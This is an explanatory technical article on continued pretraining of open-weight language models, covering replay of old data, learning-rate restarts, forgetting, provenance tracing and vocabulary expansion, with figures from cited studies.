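# Continued pretraining of released AI models: what it does to capability and safety behaviour, and how a model's origin can still be traced

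## Released base models and what later developers do with them

Continued pretraining is the further training of an existing language model on a large new body of text, by the same method originally used to train it. Developers use it to make a general model better at programming, medicine or a national language. They usually start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because training a model from scratch is expensive. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of training Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, at more than 1.5 million dollars.

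Further training of released models is widespread. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced the ancestry of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files. It found that 16% of downloads went to models made by continued pretraining and 21% to models made by supervised fine-tuning, a usually shorter kind of training on worked examples. The count includes image and speech models as well as language models. How the extra training changes a model's abilities and safety behaviour, and whether anyone can still establish where the model came from, depend on what the model consists of and how much its first developer published.

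### Tokens, weights and loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities. A small model may have little more than a hundred million weights and a large one hundreds of billions, arranged in layers of matrices. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how wide they are and how they connect.

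Pretraining starts from random weights. The training program feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that really follow, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right tokens likelier. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. The error that training reduces is the next-token loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token:

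$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability of the token at position t given everything before it. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. *Discrete Diffusion Models for Language Generation* (2025) gives an equivalent definition, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities. If a model gives the three tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. The perplexity is then 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

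Even small reductions in loss are useful. In *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models*, Faroz (2025) trained a model with 125 million weights on educational web pages and reduced its loss from about 2.35 to about 2.03, which lowered its perplexity from 10.5 to 7.6. These figures are only comparable between models that tokenize text in the same way, because a model with a smaller vocabulary needs more tokens for the same sentence and each token is easier to predict.

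### The usual order of training

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the whole training sequence for a model with 375 billion weights. Each stage started from the weights produced by the previous one. Pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The next stage kept the same objective but used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. It also extended the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

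The last stage was post-training. The team used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This produced five specialist versions, which the team merged by arithmetic on their weights. A final round of supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations of good behaviour, filled the remaining gaps. Many developers also use preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

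A base model, in the strict sense, is a model that has not been post-trained. It continues text, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by writing more questions in the same style. It has not been deliberately trained to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Hugging Face uses the term more loosely: the "base model" field on a model's page names the model the developer started from, whether or not it was chat-trained.

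Many developers call the stage between pretraining and post-training mid-training. Both *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) and *OctoThinker* (2025) note that the term has no agreed definition, and *OctoThinker* lists expansion into new domains and languages among the aims of mid-training. Mid-training is technically hard to tell from continued pretraining, and the practical difference is who does it. A developer training its own model has the original data and a complete record of the run, while an outsider who starts from a released model generally has neither. The outsider's version predates the term mid-training. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020) called it domain-adaptive pretraining and found that it consistently improved performance on tasks from the target domain.

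### Continued pretraining and fine-tuning

Faroz makes the standard distinction between continued pretraining, which uses unlabelled text to give a model broad knowledge of a field, and fine-tuning, which uses labelled examples to train it for a particular task. In continued pretraining, every token of the corpus normally counts towards the loss. Supervised fine-tuning of an assistant also trains the model to predict tokens, but usually only the tokens in the example answer count. Preference training and reinforcement learning replace the token-prediction objective with a different one.

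Continued pretraining also usually uses far more data than fine-tuning. For *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama 3.1 8B to Estonian with 47.9 billion tokens of continued pretraining, then fine-tuned it on 766,000 pairs of instructions and responses. Continued pretraining tends to change every weight, whereas fine-tuning often trains far fewer numbers. The most common way to do this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer can then add the product to the original matrix permanently and publish what looks like an ordinary set of weights.

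There is no sharp line between continued pretraining and fine-tuning. Faroz used 1 billion tokens for what he calls continued pretraining, while the K2 Team used 330 billion for supervised fine-tuning. The kinds of text also overlap. Dorkin and colleagues included 7.4 billion tokens of instruction-style material in their pretraining mixture. The label alone is therefore a poor guide to how much the training changed the model. This matters most for safety, where much of the evidence comes from short fine-tuning of chat models. A result from a few thousand examples may not hold for a base model trained on fifty billion more tokens, and it could overstate or understate the effect.

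### What a release contains and what it withholds

A typical open-weight release consists of the weights, a configuration file that describes the architecture, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a licence and some documentation. According to Luo and colleagues, developers generally withhold the exact training data, the order of that data during training and the complete state of the training run.

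Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a published checklist of what developers disclose. The 27 open-weight entries met an average of 5.2 criteria. Twenty-three of them stated the size of the training data, but none met the criteria for its breakdown by domain, for data that outsiders could reconstruct or for access to the training code. The criteria are strict, and partial disclosure could still score zero. However, Longpre and colleagues also found a decline in disclosure among the models people use, with those that had disclosed and available training data falling from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

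The biggest problem for later developers is the missing training data. To keep a model from losing old abilities, they want to mix in text like that used in the original training, a technique known as replay, but this requires knowing what the original text was. Dorkin and colleagues could not get the training data of Llama 3.1, so they estimated its make-up from remarks in Meta's report and substituted public collections of English, code and mathematics. The missing data also makes it hard for investigators to tell whether a bias or a suspiciously good benchmark score came from the first developer's training or the second's.

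The order of the training data affects the result. Luo and colleagues trained on the same pool of text twice, once shuffled and once with the better-rated documents placed late. By their estimate, the shuffled version would have needed about 1.65 times as much training to do as well. Without the order, a later developer cannot tell which material the model saw last, and an investigator cannot rerun the training and compare the results.

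Developers who start from published weights alone also lack the optimiser state. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (the directions in which the weight should move) and one of their squares, and uses them to scale each step. Without the saved state, developers have to build these averages up again. The K2 Team's experience suggests that this is more an inconvenience than a barrier. Halfway through pretraining, the team deliberately discarded the optimiser state, gradually raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps and trained on another 8 trillion tokens. The loss averaged 0.88 just before the break and 1.10 over the first 100 steps after it, but the team changed the data mixture at the same time, so the increase can't all be attributed to the restart. With the optimiser state and the next batch of data, an outside investigator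 could also recompute the next training step and check the result against the published weights.

A few developers publish nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (2025) came with the actual tokens used in each stage of base training, and the K2 Team released 380 intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) across six models. Early checkpoints are useful evidence of origin because they can show that a model's training started from random weights rather than someone else's.

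Gensyn (2026) points out in *OPEN-1B* that even a full release doesn't prove how a model was trained. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and the order varies with the hardware. Even an honest rerun therefore produces weights that differ from the published ones, so it can't rule out undisclosed data or a planted backdoor. Gensyn fixed the order of every operation so that anyone can replay any single step of its model's training on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same bits.

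### Descent, imitation and shared design

One model descends from another if it was built from the other's weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) calls the original model the parent and the later one the child. As a reason to trace descent, it gives the example of a company that pays a vendor to fine-tune a specified model and may want to check that the vendor did so. Provenance is broader and covers the starting weights as well as the data, developers and licences at every step.

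A model can share another model's architecture without being derived from its weights. For three of its smaller models, the K2 Team took the number of layers, the width and the attention layout from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, then trained from random weights. Luo and colleagues did much the same with the design of Qwen3-1.7B. In both cases, the configuration files closely resemble those of Qwen3, but this resemblance is not evidence of where the weights came from. A model can also be derived from another and have a different architecture. Llama 3.2 3B has fewer layers than Llama 3.1 8B, the model Meta cut down to make it, yet Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) could match the layers of the two models in *Independence Tests for Language Models*.

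Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, is harder to distinguish from descent. The student may pick up the teacher's knowledge, its phrasing and even its habit of giving the wrong name for itself, so similar answers are weak evidence of descent. But the student inherits none of the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat two models as independent if they began from separate random weights, even when both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's answers. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) state in *modelDNA*, a tool that looks for signs of common origin in weight files, that no test of the weights can detect distillation, which means that dissimilar weights don't rule it out.

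A model can inherit weights from one model and be distilled from another. The Estonian model of Dorkin and colleagues descends from Llama 3.1 8B, but some of its fine-tuning examples came from Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, which is a form of distillation. For one version, the team also subtracted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B from those of Meta's chat model and added the difference to their model's weights, making the chat model a second parent. A full account of that version's provenance would list all three sources, although Gemma contributed no weights.

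### From base model to product

Typically, a laboratory publishes a base model, and someone else converts the files to a smaller numerical format (quantisation) and uploads them under a new name. A second company then continues the pretraining on its own corpus, post-trains the result, perhaps merges it with a related model, and puts it in an application under its own brand. Users of the application see only a product name and a text box. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 in much this way (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

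The record can break at any of these steps, starting with the upload. Hugging Face lets developers name a parent model but doesn't require it or check the answer, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite a survey in which more than 60% of the models on the site documented no parent. Training data is documented even less often. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Trust the Label* that only 7.1% of models there declare their training datasets.

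Many licences require later developers to pass on their terms, which should preserve some of a model's history but often doesn't. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that when a derivative's licence differs from its parent model's, the new licence is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires a copy of the parent's licence.

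Jewitt and colleagues followed chains from dataset to model to application in which all three declared a licence. Across all licence types, the licence category stayed the same 65.4% of the time from dataset to model and 86.4% of the time from model to application. Licences written specifically for machine learning did worst at the second step, where their category was kept only 4.2% of the time. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder, an open code model, and declared a licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's licence category. The sample covers popular models whose developers had declared their data, so it leaves out the great majority that declare nothing. If a company offers its product only as an online service, outsiders can't examine the weights either, only the model's answers and whatever the company discloses.

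## How continued pretraining is run: data, learning rate and replay

The simplest way to continue a model's pretraining is to load the published weights and train only on the new corpus. The model then learns the new text but tends to forget part of what it knew. Most decisions in a run, from which base model to use to when to stop, are meant to increase learning and reduce forgetting. Researchers track both with validation loss, the next-token loss on text held out of training. They compute it separately on text from the new corpus and on text like the original training data. A rise in the loss on the old kind of text is the usual measure of forgetting.

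### Choosing the base and cleaning the corpus

Larger base models forget less. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) took base models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and trained them further on small samples from 12 domains. Without pretraining text in the mixture, the smaller models forgot much more than the larger ones, and some lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining.

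The length of the original training also matters. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained two copies of a base model with 6 million weights, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. They then trained both on Spanish while penalising changes to their English predictions. The lightly trained copy improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the heavily trained copy could improve only by losing some English, which the researchers attribute to a lack of spare capacity. Developers often train small models for a very long time because they cost less to run, so a small model with excellent benchmark scores may be a poor base for a large new corpus. The effect may be weaker in a typical base model with 7 billion weights, which is about a thousand times larger than the one tested.

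The availability of the original training data can also influence which model developers choose. For *H2LooP Spark Preview*, Singh, Nipane and colleagues (2026) chose the 7-billion-weight base model of Olmo 3 partly because its training data and code are public. They adapted it to embedded software, the code that runs inside devices such as sensors and car controllers.

Their corpus started as 76.4 GB of material from 818 pairs of a code repository and the datasheet for the hardware it controls. A language model matched the sections of each datasheet to the code that implements them. The team then cut the text into pieces of up to about 2,000 tokens, preferably at file or function boundaries. They removed separator lines, ASCII art and long repetitions, and rejected any piece that was more than 70% such debris. Each piece also had to contain recognisable code or at least 20 words of ordinary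 language. About 23.5 billion tokens remained.

The team tested the model on nine public repositories held out of the new corpus. One was the Linux kernel, which may well have been in the base model's original pretraining data. This kind of test shows whether the second round of training generalises beyond the files it used, but not how the model performs on code that was in neither round.

### The objective and the replay share

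When a developer mixes old text into the new corpus, training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-p)\,L_{\text{new}} + p\,L_{\text{old}}$$

Here L_new is the next-token loss on the new corpus, L_old is the loss on the old text, and p is the replay share, the probability that the next training example comes from the old text.

If p is zero, the objective does not include the old text. The model uses the same weights for both kinds of text, so a change that lowers the loss on German may raise the loss on English, and training makes the change regardless. This is the basic cause of forgetting. Replay counteracts it by adding a gradient that helps keep the loss on old text low.

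Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, traced the process step by step in base models with 106 million to 1.7 billion weights. They compared each run with a model that kept training on the old text and a model trained on the new text from the start. The continued model's loss began on the first model's loss curve and moved towards the second's. It moved faster when the two corpora were less alike, but the size of the shift didn't depend on how far pretraining had got before the switch. Replay slows the shift because mixing in old text keeps the data closer to what the model trained on before.

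When the number of training tokens is fixed, replaying more old data leaves less room for new data. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) pretrained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, then trained it on another 200 billion tokens, mainly German web text. Raising the replay share from 5% to 25% reduced the German text from 190 billion tokens to 150 billion and increased the replayed Pile text from 10 billion to 50 billion.

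| Replay share | German tokens | Replayed tokens | Final German loss | Final loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 billion | 0 | 1.11 | 3.56 |
| 5% | 190 billion | 10 billion | 1.12 | 2.57 |
| 25% | 150 billion | 50 billion | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 100 billion | 100 billion | 1.22 | 2.24 |

Before the German training, the model's loss on the Pile was 2.17, a perplexity of 8.8. After it, Pile perplexity was 35 without replay, 13.1 with 5% replay and 10.3 with 25% replay. German perplexity was 3.06 with 5% replay and 3.19 with 25%. Raising replay from 5% to 25% therefore removed more than half of the remaining forgetting, but it also cut the German tokens by about a fifth and made German performance slightly worse. A developer who wants a bilingual model would probably accept that trade-off, but one who only needs German might not.

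The combined loss would be misleading here. From the final values in the table, it is 0.95 × 1.12 + 0.05 × 2.57 = 1.19 for the 5% run and 0.75 × 1.16 + 0.25 × 2.33 = 1.45 for the 25% run. The 25% run forgot less but has the higher combined loss, because more of its mixture was English text, which has a higher loss. Developers have to record the two losses separately to compare replay shares.

Much smaller replay shares can be enough when the new corpus is small. Bethune and colleagues recommend 1% as a rule of thumb, because in their experiments it largely prevented forgetting and barely worsened results on the new domain. But they used at most 30 million tokens of new text, and the rule doesn't carry over to long training in a new language. In the German experiment, 1% replay still left the loss on the Pile at 2.83, far above where it started.

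### Why a published checkpoint is awkward to restart

In a typical pretraining run, the learning rate rises quickly to a peak and then falls along a cosine curve to about a tenth of the peak. Large steps let the model learn quickly, and the small steps at the end bring the loss down further. Developers usually publish the final checkpoint because it performs best. If training continues at the low rate used at the end of the run, the model learns new text slowly, but raising the rate again undoes some of the benefit of having lowered it.

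Ibrahim and colleagues tested these options on a model whose learning rate had fallen from 0.0003 to 0.00003. Continuing at the low rate caused the least forgetting, but also the least learning when the new text was German. Raising the rate to around its old peak (re-warming) and lowering it again (re-decaying) clearly improved results on the new text but caused more forgetting, so they added replay to limit this. The combination of all three comes from their paper, although others had already used each part.

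In the recipe, the learning rate rises back to its old peak over the first 1% of steps, then falls along a new cosine curve to a tenth of that peak. The length of the rise made little difference after 50 billion tokens, but skipping it caused a brief spike in the loss. The team discarded the optimiser state at the start of the second run, as an outside developer would have to.

They compared the recipe with training a new model from scratch on the old and new text together, which takes more compute. They tested base models with 405 million and about 10 billion weights. The replay share was 5% for the move to a newer English collection and 25% for the move to German. Each figure below is the average of the loss on old text and the loss on new text.

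| Model and new text | Replay share | Continued pretraining | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million weights, English | 5% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| 10 billion weights, English | 5% | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| 405 million weights, German | 25% | 1.75 | 1.75 |

For a developer who already has the base model, the English update took half as many tokens as retraining, and the German update took 40% as many. The team ran each setting only once and did not try German at the larger size. It also did not remove overlaps between the German training and test text, which could make the German losses artificially low, though the retrained model had the same advantage.

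Re-warming causes some forgetting even without new text. When Ibrahim and colleagues restarted the model on the Pile, its loss on the Pile rose by as much as 0.1. That loss rose by as much as 0.35 when they used the same schedule with the newer English collection. So a noticeable part of the early increase comes from the higher learning rate, and the model recovered from it only slowly.

Starting from an earlier checkpoint, saved before the learning rate fell, avoids much of this problem. Wang and colleagues call a checkpoint's remaining room for improvement its loss potential, and measure it as the final learning rate of pretraining divided by the peak rate. It ranges from 0, if the rate fell to zero, to 1, if the rate never fell. In their experiments, checkpoints with a higher loss potential ended with a lower loss on the new domain, both with and without re-warming.

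Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found a similar advantage in base models with 150 million weights. They compared the usual restart with a single uninterrupted schedule that placed the new material at the end, while the learning rate was falling. To match the uninterrupted run, the restarted one would have needed 2.8 to 9.9 times as much new material, depending on the domain. They suspect the restart did worse because it discarded the optimiser state and re-warmed the learning rate.

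Both teams ask developers to publish a checkpoint from before the learning rate decays, and Kotha and Liang would also like the optimiser state. Ibrahim and colleagues report that when DeepSeek trained its own DeepSeek-V2 model on 6 trillion more tokens to improve the model's coding, it started from a checkpoint from before the decay and used 30% replay.

### How the two learning rates affect forgetting

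Marek and colleagues studied how the learning rates used in pretraining and in later training affect forgetting. They pretrained base models with 6 million weights on English at different learning rates, stopping each at the same English loss, and then trained them on Spanish until they reached the same Spanish loss. The models that forgot least had a high learning rate in pretraining and a low one afterwards.

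The benefit of a high pretraining rate may come from the flatter minima it produces, meaning sets of weights that can change slightly without much effect on the loss. An outside developer can choose only the rate for continued pretraining. Lowering that rate reduces forgetting, but with diminishing returns, and the number of steps needed grows in inverse proportion, so a tenth of the rate takes about ten times as many steps. With replay, the tiny models could train on Spanish at a high rate without forgetting much English, so they reached the target sooner.

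Trying many learning rates at full scale takes too much computation for developers of large models. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, estimate a good learning rate from the checkpoint's loss on the new corpus. They first train small models from scratch on that corpus to find how much computation it takes to reach a given loss and which learning rate gets there with the least. They then use the checkpoint's loss to work out how much computation a new model would have needed to do equally well on the corpus. They add the computation planned for the run and choose the learning rate that suits the total. A larger total calls for a lower learning rate and a larger batch (the number of examples the model processes at each step).

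They tested the method with 55 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. For a model with 8 billion weights, it predicted a learning rate of 0.00005, and the trained model averaged 51.3 on a set of benchmarks. At ten times that rate the average fell to 47.6, with particularly large losses in mathematical reasoning. At a slightly lower rate of 0.00003 it was 51.0. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, also did much worse when the rate was too high. If a developer has to guess, a rate that is somewhat too low seems safer than one that is too high.

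### Replay without the original data

Developers who don't have the original training data usually replay public text instead, as Dorkin and colleagues did for Estonian. Marek and colleagues found that the model itself can supply the replay text. A language model can generate samples from something close to its own training distribution, so a developer can produce this text before training starts.

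This works even with chat models. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text that resembled pretraining data, including the start of a medical paper, a piece on the Cinderella story and a Python program. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge.

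They compared two ways of using replay text. The first is the ordinary next-token loss. The second penalises any change in the model's predictions on the replay text:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}\right)$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the original and new models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. To compute the penalty, the developer has to keep a frozen copy of the original model and run it on the replay text.

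With the penalty, forgetting almost disappeared, whether the replay text came from the model itself or from the public training data of Olmo 3. With the ordinary loss, replaying the Olmo 3 data caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the ordinary loss made the model learn the Olmo 3 text as another new distribution, while the penalty only trained it to keep its predictions the same.

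This result is a warning for anyone who substitutes public text, but it comes from short fine-tuning of one small chat model. Substitute text has worked in other settings. Kotha and Liang continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque and used a public web collection in place of Meta's unpublished data. Accuracy on a Basque reasoning test was 2% higher than with Basque alone.

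Some variants change the training steps as well as the data. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) combines replay with Reptile, a method that periodically moves the weights part way back towards an earlier copy. Models trained with this combination retained more old knowledge and learned new tasks better, with very little extra computation.

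### When replay helps the new domain

The Basque result is surprising because one would expect old text to help only with old abilities. Kotha and Liang examined the effect in more controlled conditions. They trained base models with 150 million weights on ordinary web text, then on 4 million tokens from a target domain (mathematics, code or instruction-following examples). Each run used 4 billion tokens of training in total. In all three domains, replaying some web text during the second stage lowered the loss on the target. The gain was equivalent to having up to 1.87 times as much target data.

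Replay most likely helps by reducing overfitting. There is so little target text that the model sees each passage several times and starts to memorise it, and mixing in web text limits this. Bethune and colleagues also found that a little replay could lower the loss on a small new corpus, and they give the same explanation. Replay helped most when the target material was rare in pretraining, and it stopped helping when Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the target data into the first stage.

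They also saw a benefit in a chat model. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites worked better when they mixed in general instruction-following examples, with gains of up to 4.5%. In this test and the Basque one, however, they added replay to the target data, which made the run longer, whereas in Ibrahim and colleagues' German experiment replay took the place of some target text.

Singh and colleagues, by contrast, report that embedded code alone gave better results in their domain than any mixture they tried. They had billions of tokens of new text, so overfitting was probably less of a danger and each replayed token took time away from useful material. They also used LoRA with an unusually high rank of 512, which trained about 839 million parameters instead of all 7 billion weights. They argue that LoRA also reduces forgetting, but this is not certain. When Marek and colleagues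 compared methods on a base model with 205 million weights, the LoRA version learned less than the fully trained one and forgot more.

### Choosing the replay text during training

A fixed replay share spends the same effort on old text throughout the run, although the model has forgotten nothing at the start and later forgets some subjects more than others. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the share change as training proceeds. At each step their program collects twice as many candidate passages as it needs, half of them new and half old. It gives each passage a score and trains on the half with the highest scores:

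$$\text{score}(x) = \begin{cases} \ell_{\text{current}}(x) - \ell_{\text{specialist}}(x) & \text{for new text} \\ \ell_{\text{current}}(x) - \ell_{\text{base}}(x) & \text{for old text} \end{cases}$$

Here ℓ is the loss on the passage. The specialist is a copy of the base model that has already trained on the new corpus without replay, so a new passage's score measures how much the current model still has to learn from it. An old passage's score measures how much worse the model has become on it since continued pretraining began. Suppose the current model's loss on a legal passage is 1.4 and the specialist's is 1.1, while the current model's loss on an old news article has risen from 2.0 to 2.2. The legal passage scores 0.3 and the article 0.2, so the legal passage ranks higher. As the model learns the law, the scores of new passages fall and old passages start to be selected.

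The team tested the method in continued pretraining on legal and German text. In the legal test, which used Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 and its original training data, the model learned the new text as well as it did with a fixed 10% replay share. Its loss on general text rose by 0.071, compared with 0.125 for the fixed share, and its scores on general tests fell by an average of 4.9 points instead of 6.7. In the German test, the replay share settled at 24% overall without anyone setting it, and the program replayed the subjects the model was forgetting most.

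The original training data for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B was unavailable, so the team used Nemotron's data instead. On legal text, general loss rose by 0.031, compared with 0.075 with fixed replay, but the advantage on actual tests was smaller. Substitute text protects the abilities it covers, which may differ from those people test.

The method avoids a search for the best replay share, but it requires extra compute. The developer first has to train the specialist until it stops improving, which is a full continued pretraining run, and then has to run every candidate through the current model before each training step. The comparisons with fixed replay matched only the number of tokens used for training. A developer who would otherwise have tried two or three fixed shares may not save much compute.

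### Predicting the mixture from small runs

Scaling laws offer another way to choose the replay share. They are formulas that researchers fit to many small runs and use to predict a larger one. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, propose this one for continued pretraining:

$$L(N, D, r) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,r^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{(r+\epsilon)^{\gamma}}$$

L is the predicted loss on one kind of text, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and r is the share of the mixture made up of that kind of text. The other letters are constants the researchers fit to the results. The second term shrinks for larger models, the third shrinks with more training, and the last grows quickly when r is very small.

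A developer fits the formula twice, once for general text and once for the new domain. For a given mix, such as 20% general text and 80% domain text, the two fitted formulas predict both losses. The developer can then pick the largest domain share that keeps the loss on general text acceptable.

Que and colleagues tested the formula on the Qwen1.5 base models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion weights, using up to 26 billion tokens, nine mixtures and six domains: code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine. The formula fit the results closely, and it also predicted the general loss of a 7-billion-weight model in one test with code and 20% general text. These tests don't show that it holds for a model with 70 billion weights or a run of several hundred billion tokens.

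Another limitation is that, for any fixed mixture, the formula never predicts a higher loss after more training. In real runs, the loss on old text often rises at first and sometimes keeps rising. The formula may still be useful for comparing the ends of similar runs, but a developer can't use it to tell whether forgetting is getting worse.

In *CMR Scaling Law*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for the largest domain share at which the general loss stays within a small tolerance and has stopped rising by the end of the run. For 20 billion tokens of training with financial text, they found a limit of 29.8% for a base model with 460 million weights and 47.8% for one with 3.1 billion. The corresponding replay shares are roughly 70% and 52%, far more than the 5% or 25% that Ibrahim and colleagues used. The gap comes partly from the stricter target and the shorter runs, since the acceptable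 domain share grows with the length of training. The acceptable share also depends on the domain, so no published replay share is a safe default outside the conditions that produced it. With academic papers, which already made up about a tenth of the original data, the smaller model's limit was 36.7%.

To save compute, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that developers try several replay shares for a short time and continue with the best, since the differences between them show up very early in training.

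### Watching the loss and deciding when to stop

During a run, the loss on new text normally falls. Wang and colleagues observed that the loss on old text may rise throughout, rise and then fall part of the way back, or rise and then fall below its starting point. It can recover fully only if the original pretraining was short or the new text is similar to the old. If the base model was thoroughly trained and the new domain is distant, more training won't bring the old loss back to its starting point and only makes things worse. An early rise in the old loss is therefore a reason to stop only if it continues and the new domain is distant.

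A model can keep a low loss on general text and still do worse on tests of particular abilities, as the results with Qwen3.5 showed. Developers therefore also run benchmarks on saved checkpoints. If the base was a chat model, they need to check whether the new model still refuses dangerous requests.

With a small corpus, the loss on held-out text shows when to stop. It falls while the model learns and rises once the model starts to memorise, so Bethune and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss. With a corpus large enough to use only once, the loss may never rise, and the budget usually determines the length of the run. With a cosine schedule, the developer has to fix that length in advance. If the run stops halfway, the learning rate is still high and the loss is higher than it needs to be.

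Ibrahim and colleagues tried schedules that hold the learning rate constant and lower it only in a short final phase. In a model with 405 million weights, these schedules ended at about the same loss as a cosine schedule. The team tested them only on further portions of the same English collection, so it is unclear how well they work on a new domain. They are useful in practice because the developer can begin the final phase at any time, and can later train on the next corpus from the checkpoint saved just before that phase.

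## Changing the vocabulary, the architecture or the number of parents

The continued pretraining described so far changes the values of a model's weights but not their number or arrangement. Developers can also add tokens to the vocabulary, enlarge or shrink the network, or combine several models into one. Each of these changes keeps some of the parent's weights and replaces, removes or mixes others.

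### Adding tokens for a new language

A tokenizer built mainly on English text has few tokens for other scripts, so it splits words in those scripts into many small pieces. In *RakutenAI-7B*, Levine, Huang and colleagues (2024) adapted Mistral 7B to Japanese for the company Rakuten. Mistral's 32,000 tokens covered so few kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese, that the tokenizer broke a large proportion of them into separate bytes. Japanese text therefore took more than one token per character, so it was slow to process and less of it fit in the context window.

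The team added 16,000 tokens chosen for Japanese to the vocabulary, bringing it to 48,000, and trained the model on about 175 billion tokens of text. The model averaged 62.8 on a set of Japanese tests and 60.5 on English ones. Another Japanese model built on the same Mistral checkpoint scored 59.1 and 56.1. The two models also differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new vocabulary contributed.

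Adding tokens to a model's vocabulary keeps most of the parent model as the starting point. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token it can read, and usually a second one for each token it can predict. In Mistral 7B each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so 16,000 new tokens add about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the model. The old tokens' embeddings and all the layers between the input and output embeddings start from Mistral's values. Some developers replace the whole tokenizer instead, but *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (2026) favours expansion for models that should keep their original languages.

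The new embeddings need starting values. By default, Hugging Face's software sets each one to the average of all existing embeddings plus a little noise, so at first the model can hardly tell the new tokens apart. A better method is to take the fragments into which the old tokenizer would have cut the new token, and average their embeddings:

$$e(\tau) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, e(s_i)$$

Here τ is the new token, s₁ to sₙ are its old fragments, e is an embedding, and the shares w add up to 1. With equal shares, the embedding of a new token made of two old fragments starts halfway between theirs.

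*Beyond Initialization Loss* (Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 ways of setting these values. The team added 25,600 Hindi tokens to a 30-billion-weight Nvidia model, which reduced the average Hindi word from 1.95 tokens to 1.25. The best method used equal shares for the input embeddings and gave longer fragments larger shares for the output embeddings. Averaging tends to shrink embeddings, so the team also scaled the input embeddings up to the typical size of existing Hindi embeddings.

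After 50 training steps, the loss on held-out Hindi text was 2.72 with this method and 5.53 with the default, which needed about 321 steps to catch up. On a Hindi knowledge test, this method led by 25 points after 500 steps but by only 6.4 after 3,500. The loss before any training was a poor predictor of which method would work best, so the team recommends a trial of about 50 steps.

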